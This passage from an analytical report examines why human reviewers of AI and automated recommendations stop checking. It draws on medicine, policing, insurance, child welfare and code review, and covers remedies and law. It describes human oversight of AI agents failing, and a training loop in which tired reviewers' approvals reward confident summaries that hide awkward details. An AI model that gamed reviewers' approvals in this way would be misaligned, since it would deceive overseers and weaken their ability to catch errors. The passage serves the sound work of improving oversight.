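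Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the message and left the error in. An auditor who treated every edited draft as properly reviewed would have counted these doctors as careful. Oscar could make the same mistake if he assumed that every note David adds to a request shows that David checked the important facts.

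The study was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive their replies. Two reports from practice suggest that doctors often rely on the drafts less than they did in this study. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 messages and from a blank reply in the rest. They kept more than 10% of the suggested text in only 227 messages, about a quarter of the total. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

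A clinician who writes a new reply can't pass on an error by missing it in the draft. These studies did not add errors to the drafts on purpose, so they don't measure how many errors clinicians caught in the text they kept. If the drafts improve and clinicians keep more of the text, the share of errors they catch will matter more.

Wrong advice can have a large effect even on specialists. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

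| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made a big difference when the suggestion was wrong and almost none when it was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would learn little about which of them could catch an error. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and their 30% error rate is higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. Reviewers who see errors less often may be less prepared for them.

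Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

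| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If these averages cover all six cases, as the design suggests, the harm in the three affected cases was probably greater. Because both groups received advice, the trial shows that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with perfect advice, but not whether they would have done better with none. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped to some extent.

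### Rejecting by habit

Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations, and medication alerts are the classic example. Long before language models, hospitals used prescribing software that warned doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so doctors got used to dismissing them.

Suppose a doctor dismisses 100 alerts, of which 90 are irrelevant and ten are important. The doctor's detection rate is 100%, because the irrelevant alerts are the wrong recommendations and the doctor rejected them all. But f is also 100%, and ten patients may receive a dangerous medicine. A hospital therefore has to measure both d and f. If it rewarded David only for catching wrong isolations, he could get a perfect score by never isolating anything.

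Alerts that doctors follow can also do harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. An override rate, whether high or low, doesn't show that doctors are telling good alerts from bad ones.

### Police and risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she has reported him for domestic violence. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. The level helps determine whether the woman gets follow-up calls, regular patrols or round-the-clock protection, so an officer who accepts a low risk level is in effect approving little protection.

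Officials told the New York Times that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, in an investigation that The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, traces that figure to work published in 2014, and the system has changed several times since then.

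Eticas also explains that officers can raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, so some "acceptances" may be disagreements that officers couldn't record. The hospital would have the same problem if David had an "Approve" button but no way to propose a milder action.

Researchers have to look at what happened later to find out whether officers accept wrong scores. The Times analysed judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Some later accounts, including *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), give this as 55 of 247. But 247 is the total number of assessed women killed since 2007, and the ministry had declined to release their scores.

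At the time of the investigation, 83% of women with active cases were in the two lowest categories, compared with 56% of the 98 who were killed. Women with low scores were therefore killed less often than women with higher scores, even though the latter received more protection. Some low scores will precede a murder even if everyone does their job well, because killings are rare and hard to predict, so the 55 deaths don't show that officers should have rejected 55 scores. Spain's interior ministry made a similar point in its reply, and added that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%.

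Individual cases give better evidence of what a reviewer could have noticed. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the score. Seven weeks later, her husband killed her. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the Times that the police had not interviewed them. The officer could have found reasons to raise the score, but only by gathering facts beyond the questionnaire answers.

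Other officials can also rely on the score instead of making a fresh assessment. In 2016, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police, but both relied on the same score. González Escarraman's husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

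In January 2025, Spain's government announced VioGén 2, which can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that some victims also receive personalised protection plans. These changes may improve the scores, but they don't show how carefully officers review them. Juan Jose Medina, a criminologist, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police use the tool because nobody has studied it. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has seldom let academics use VioGén's data.

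### An average of 1.2 seconds per insurance claim

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compares a treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing doesn't meet Cigna's criteria, a Cigna doctor can sign a denial. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took these figures from documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

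At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), one medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short to read a patient's file, but the average may not show how the doctors worked. Patients suing Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that its doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patient files. At that average, a batch of 1,000 would take 20 minutes. If every claim in the batch had the same fault, one careful look might be enough. But if some patients had an unusual medical reason for the treatment, a doctor would have to open their files to find it.

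The figures also don't include the share of denials that were wrong or the share of wrong recommendations that the doctors caught. They are still evidence of rubber-stamping, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't find a reason in it to disagree. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

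The courts have not settled the dispute. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims concern unfair competition and Cigna's duties to the people it insures, since its own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the six named plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

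A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August shows that only two named plaintiffs were left. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, both sides asked for more time to gather evidence. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients.

### Reviewers who caught errors

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, did better than the testers and most of the doctors. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20, but a software fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how workers responded by recalculating the correct scores and comparing them with the ones workers saw.

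Hotline workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case ("accepted it for service") for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had found real signs of risk.

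The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. The tool marked the cases with the highest predicted risk as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 57% of the cases marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked cases. They rejected many of the wrong recommendations partly because they often overrode the tool in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that workers corrected overestimates outside the highest scores.

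Workers used the tool's scores while still relying on what they heard in the call and found in the records. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71%.

The workers' access to other information probably helped. When the fault caused the tool to miss a family's history, they could still look it up in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the access and the experience contributed, but they couldn't test this because they were studying past decisions. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study includes fewer large errors than its number of cases might suggest.

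*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. That is far better than the results for patient messages, perhaps because clinicians could examine the recording themselves. In 10% of the cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with heart medicines or blood thinners.

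Human review also reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical conversations into notes. Clinicians who took part in a conversation can compare the text with what they remember, and nonsensical words are easy to see. The paper warns that missing information may be especially hard to notice, because the reviewer has to recognise something that isn't there. The missing warning about a possible blood clot was an error of this kind.

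The results in Allegheny County may not last, because the workers in the study had years of practice without the tool and their replacements will not. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after such a tool is introduced will catch as many of its errors. The same question will apply to the hospital when it hires a device approver who has never had to decide on an isolation without the AI's recommendation.

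## Why reviewers stop checking and what helps

David might approve a wrong isolation because he has answered dozens of similar requests, because wrong ones are rare, because he has more to lose than to gain from a careful check, or because he can no longer judge an isolation without the AI. A remedy for one of these causes may not fix another. For example, varying the look of the screen won't help an approver whose manager counts how many requests he closes per hour.

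Most of the evidence on remedies comes from other kinds of work:

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Fewer repeated requests | Observed with medical reminders |
| Repetition | Requests that vary in appearance | Tested on phone warnings |
| Rarity of errors | Planted test cases | Tested in laboratory searches, used at airports |
| Incentives | Protected time, no approval quotas, no penalty for rejecting | Only proposed |
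| Automation bias | Training | Tested in flight simulations, with mixed results |
| Loss of skill | Rotation and unaided practice | Only proposed |

None of the studies behind this table tested a remedy on people who approve an AI's proposed actions.

### Repetition

The more often people see something, the less they respond to it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 US students for three weeks as they downloaded and ranked phone apps. Before each download, a warning listed what the app could do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must always refuse, such as deleting their photos. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

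| Warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

Nothing bad happened to students in either group who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings warned of no real danger. Even so, the students who saw varied warnings stayed more careful than the other group. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings, which is some support for giving reviewers breaks.

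David may still become habituated even though he gets only a few requests a day. The hospital could vary how his screen looks, but he would waste time if the evidence moved on every request. A better option might be to keep the layout fixed and change how the screen highlights the most important fact.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different or required a different action. Isolation requests therefore shouldn't appear in the same pop-up box as meeting reminders.

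In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts: overload, where they get too much information to sort the useful from the useless, and desensitization, where an alert loses its effect as they get used to it. They analysed more than a million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York.

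The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, three more reminders per visit would reduce acceptance from 20% to about 7%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which acceptance of alerts about recruiting patients to a trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

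These figures don't show how many of the ignored reminders mattered. A clinician who dismisses a reminder for the third time may have had a good reason the first time. Tired clinicians also ignored reminders because that takes less effort than acting on them, whereas the hospital is worried about reviewers like David approving recommendations, which is the easier choice for him.

The closest evidence on AI recommendations comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of these pull requests in the earlier part of their record and 36.8% in the later part. Between their first and latest reviews, the average number of comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved. In the same projects, approval of code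 written by people fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers would have fewer faults to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure code quality. They did find that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which counts against a general improvement in the code. However, experienced developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

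Some users stop reviewing altogether to avoid the repetition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script, which sounds routine, but the script could contain any code.

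The most promising remedy for repetition is to remove requests that contain nothing new for the reviewer. Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeats for the same patient. If David rejects the isolation of WARD4-PC2 and the AI proposes it again an hour later, the software should ask him only if there is new evidence, and show him what has changed. Hospitals have tried sorting alerts into tiers, requiring a reason for dismissing serious ones, and using software to suppress alerts that a doctor usually ignores. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown each to be feasible. Suppression is risky because the doctor may have been ignoring important alerts too.

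### Rarity

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

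This affects how much a reviewer adds as an AI improves. Suppose the hospital's AI makes 1,000 recommendations, and David catches 70% of errors when they are common but only 40% when they are rare:

| Wrong recommendations | David catches | David misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |

The hospital is still much safer with the better AI, because only six errors get through instead of 30. But David now examines 1,000 recommendations to catch four errors.

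Haste may explain some of these misses. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond faster. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people often catch these mistakes if they can correct their answer. The hospital could therefore give David a few seconds to take back an approval, which would cost almost nothing. However, Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in more difficult searches.

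*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at. The failure of the forced delay is a reason to doubt that an "Approve" button with a built-in delay would do much by itself.

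Planted test cases have better results. The organisation adds cases with known answers to the reviewer's work and usually tells the reviewer afterwards whether they got each one right. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had students search images for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. Adding 50 images with a T in each raised the overall share to one in four, and students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images.

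The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a later experiment, students searched for two different letters, one of which made up 80% of the planted targets:

| Target | Found without planted cases | Found with planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The second increase was small enough to be chance. Eye tracking suggested that planted cases drew people's attention to similar shapes rather than making them search more thoroughly. If the hospital planted only errors caused by an outdated equipment list, David might become good at checking the list but no better at noticing that the "unfamiliar server" belongs to a supplier. The hospital would have to plant many kinds of error, and it can't plant one that nobody has thought of.

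False alarms were rare in these experiments, but other studies have found a trade-off. Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. Volunteers searched artificial images, 4% of which contained a simulated tumour. Either two people read each image, or one person did and the researchers used the time saved to add planted cases until 44% of the images contained a target. With the more realistic tumours, people who saw planted cases found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to answer "tumour", but there was no convincing evidence that they had got better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe do not recommend a clinical trial.

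The comparison was demanding because the planted cases had to outperform a second reader, not a single unaided one, but it included only seven pairs of readers, none of them radiologists. A hospital that plants wrong isolations should also count how many correct ones David rejects, since he may simply become more suspicious.

Airports have used planted cases for years. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much. The paper warns that some images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. According to Becker and colleagues, detection rose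 in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell which settings work best.

Planted cases have so far been used to measure how well reviewers check AI recommendations, as in the study of 1,053 testers, but have only been proposed as a way to make reviewers more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

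A small team would also be slow to learn how well its reviewers catch planted requests. If David gets one planted isolation per shift and catches 14 of 20, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Each test takes time he could spend on a real request. The software must also prevent a planted isolation from running if he approves it, and keep him from sending a nurse to print medication charts because of one.

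### Incentives

A reviewer can skip a check without being tired or inattentive, simply because it isn't worth their while. Checking pays the reviewer only if:

s × b × d × L > c

Here L is the loss from a wrong approval, s is the share of that loss the reviewer bears, b is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an AI proposes payments to a company's suppliers. One in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong payment costs the company $5,000. A careful check finds 80% of errors but takes $10 worth of the reviewer's time. The check is worth an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $40 to the company. A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss, for example through a worse appraisal, gains only $4. After subtracting the $10 of time, each check gives the company a net gain of $30 but leaves the reviewer with a net loss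 of $6.

Each remedy changes a different part of this calculation:

- **Protected time** lowers the reviewer's own cost. If the company sets aside hours for review and expects nothing else during them, a check might cost the reviewer $2 instead of $10, and the $4 gain is then enough.
- **An approval quota** does the opposite. A reviewer who must finish 80 cases a day pays for every careful check by falling behind, so the company should not set one.
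- **A penalty for rejecting** reduces the reward for finding an error. In this example, a missed error costs the reviewer $500. If each rejection brings $300 worth of forms and arguments, the gain from a check falls to 0.01 × 0.8 × ($500 − $300) = $1.60, which is too little even with protected time.

The UK Home Office's immigration tool has a small version of this penalty, since officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

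Mitchell and colleagues propose rewarding good oversight and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They would also keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. None of these proposals has been tested directly, but laboratory work suggests that rewards can help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same, although rarity still had a stronger effect on search than reward did.

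A bonus for each rejection would encourage David to reject correct isolation recommendations. To reward accuracy, the hospital needs some recommendations it already knows are correct and some it knows are wrong.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Training reduced one kind of error in the flight simulations, but the hospital would probably gain more by letting David review isolations without doing another job at the same time. Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the few remedies that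 researchers have tested on AI advice.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a problem that develops more slowly. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Because that person seldom does the work, their skills fade. They also know less about the current situation than someone who has been in control all along. When they do have to take over, the problem is usually an uncommon one that takes more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant have skills from running it themselves, but their successors will not.

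*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) offers some evidence that this happens with AI. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight, on the screen, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

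That is a loss of about a fifth within months, among experienced doctors. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the clinics. The doctors did the examinations themselves, with the AI's help. An approver like David does less of the underlying work, so he might lose skill faster, but the study doesn't show this.

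As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without the AI, and that organisations move them between tasks or between assisted and unaided versions of the same task. The hospital could hide the AI's recommendation in one of every ten non-urgent cases and have David work out a response from the logs. He would be slower, and perhaps less accurate at first, but the hospital would find out whether he can still do the job. To let him practise on urgent cases, it could use old incidents as exercises.

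Yu and colleagues suggest another form of rotation, in which a team spreads reviews so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's code. This is meant to limit habituation, but it is also untested. The drawback is that reviewers catch more errors in work they know well. If the hospital replaced David with someone who had never visited the wards, the new reviewer might be less bored but lack the knowledge to spot errors.

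### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these causes into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer needs to know what is going on, think critically and understand the work. People keep these abilities by using them, but an AI agent takes over much of the work that would exercise them. As the agent improves, the overseer has to step in less often and is less prepared when they must.

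Reviewer fatigue can create a feedback loop in AI training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approvals, and a tired reviewer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favor confident summaries that leave out awkward details, making problems even harder for the next reviewer to notice. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers measure approval but want well-checked, correct actions.

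Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views:

| Alternative view | Their answer |
|---|---|
| The effects are modest, and people will adapt as they did to search engines | A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Agents are also changing too fast for people to adapt in time. |
| Better explanations and logs will solve the problem | They help, but reviewers need the very abilities that are fading in order to use them. No screen can fix long shifts or a reviewer who lacks the right knowledge. |
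| Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary | This relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated. Training on people's preferences also can't replace oversight if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. |

The argument against the second view is convincing, because reviewers in several experiments accepted wrong answers even though good evidence was one click away, and a better screen doesn't change quotas or night shifts.

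It is plausible that overseeing AI itself makes reviewers worse at catching errors, and Bainbridge's reasoning supports this, but the evidence from Mitchell and colleagues is indirect. They rely partly on people's own accounts and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether reviewers catch fewer errors after a year in the job. Most of their evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who only approve its actions. Testing the claim would require a study that follows the same approvers over time and measures how many known errors they catch.

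Breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors don't rely on the reviewer's judgment in the moment, so they can still work after that judgment has declined. Training reviewers to notice their own fatigue lacks this advantage, because it relies on the judgment of someone who is already tired.

### Redesigning review or automating it

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to redesign human review. Anthropic has instead replaced most routine approvals in Claude Code with an automated check, which stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The number of actions is another argument for automation, because David could not read every step of a hundred agents even with protected time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of AI agents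 can fail.

The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. They disagree mainly about how much a person should do in ordinary cases. If automated checks handle all of those cases, David will see only rare and difficult requests, and people lose skill and miss errors under those conditions.

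Much depends on which cases the person receives. Suppose 100 of the AI's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an automated check flags 89 of them along with four correct ones:

| What David reviews | Recommendations | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 10% |
| Only what the check passed | 907 | 1.2% |
| Only what the check flagged | 93 | 96% |

Having David review what the check has passed is a poor use of his time, because he has almost as much work as before and errors are about eight times rarer. Reviewing what it has flagged takes a tenth of the work and gives him plenty of errors to find, but he may start rejecting by habit, and he never sees the 11 errors that the check missed. The hospital could add a small random sample of passed recommendations to his queue and have him examine them thoroughly. The sample would also show how often the check misses errors.

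People can do things that an automated check can't. David can phone the ward and learn about a computer that isn't on the equipment list. He can ask whether the hospital wants the action at all, as when a colleague questions Priya's definition of an unused computer. He may also notice a kind of failure that nobody has written a rule for. These take time and curiosity, and he can't do them forty times an hour.

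People may also supervise in ways other than approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let agents run without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. This kind of supervision suits a coding agent, whose mistakes a developer can often reverse, better than a system whose actions take effect at once.

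The hospital could reasonably automate virus scans and similar routine actions, use a check to screen the rest, and give David a short queue of flagged and high-stakes isolations with enough time for each. He would also need regular unaided practice, because the queue alone wouldn't keep his skills up. No study has tested this combination.

### Blame for approvers who had little control

When an approved action goes wrong, the log shows who approved it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

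One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots lost control while flying by hand. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish argues that automation contributed to those errors by leaving pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returning control to them at a difficult moment.

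An approval log makes this kind of blame easy. Suppose David approves an isolation at 03:40, after 90 other requests, on a screen that omits the medication records. The log shows that he clicked "Approve", but it may not show that the hospital chose the queue length, the screen's content and the number of people on shift. An organisation can also come to value an approver mainly as someone to hold responsible, and then it has little reason to improve the review.

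Blaming reviewers for missed errors helps solve the incentive problem only if they can find the errors. Blame raises s, the share of the loss that the reviewer bears, but in the supplier example, a screen that hides the important facts might cut the chance of finding an error from 80% to 10%. Even a reviewer who bore the whole loss would then gain only 0.01 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $5 from a $10 check. That reviewer might reject everything to be safe, or look for another job.

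A fairer investigation would first ask what David could have known and done, then what he clicked. If the screen showed the missing fact, he had ten minutes, and he could have rejected the recommendation without consequences for himself, the hospital can reasonably hold him responsible for a careless approval. If not, the people who designed the queue and the screen should answer for it. To make this possible, the hospital can record the queue length and staffing level with each approval, alongside the saved copy of the screen.

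## What the law counts as human review

Several laws treat a decision differently if no person really made it, so a court or regulator may have to settle that question after a wrong approval. Under these laws, the answer mostly depends on whether the reviewer was competent, had the authority to change the outcome, and could see the basis of the recommendation. Few of the laws mention time, although a reviewer needs it to use their competence, authority and access to information.

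Most of these laws protect the people a decision affects, so they usually won't cover isolating a ward computer. But suppose the hospital's AI also recommends suspending the pharmacist whose computer copied 4,000 patient records, and Helen, a personnel manager, has to approve the suspension. The hospital may have to show that Helen examined the case.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed.

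Regulators don't accept that an organisation can avoid this rule just by having someone click "Approve". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the GDPR, equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. In 2019, the ICO, the UK's information regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of its EU counterparts as requiring reviewers to weigh up the recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

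The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

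The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how the score worked.

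If the hospital buys risk scores for its staff from an outside company, and Helen suspends nearly everyone with a high score, the company may be making the decisions even though Helen signs them. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to the hospital's own AI, because the court stressed that the case involved three parties. The court also didn't say how often a customer must follow a score to draw on it "strongly".

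The ruling gives legal weight to something like an approval rate, which will be high even for a careful reviewer if the scores are good. The ICO's 2019 position was fairer to such a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Helen could use good records to show that she had assessed it.

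### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since put this idea into law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition has applied in full since 5 February 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

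The Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A prompt with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons would provide that opportunity even if the person answering never read it.

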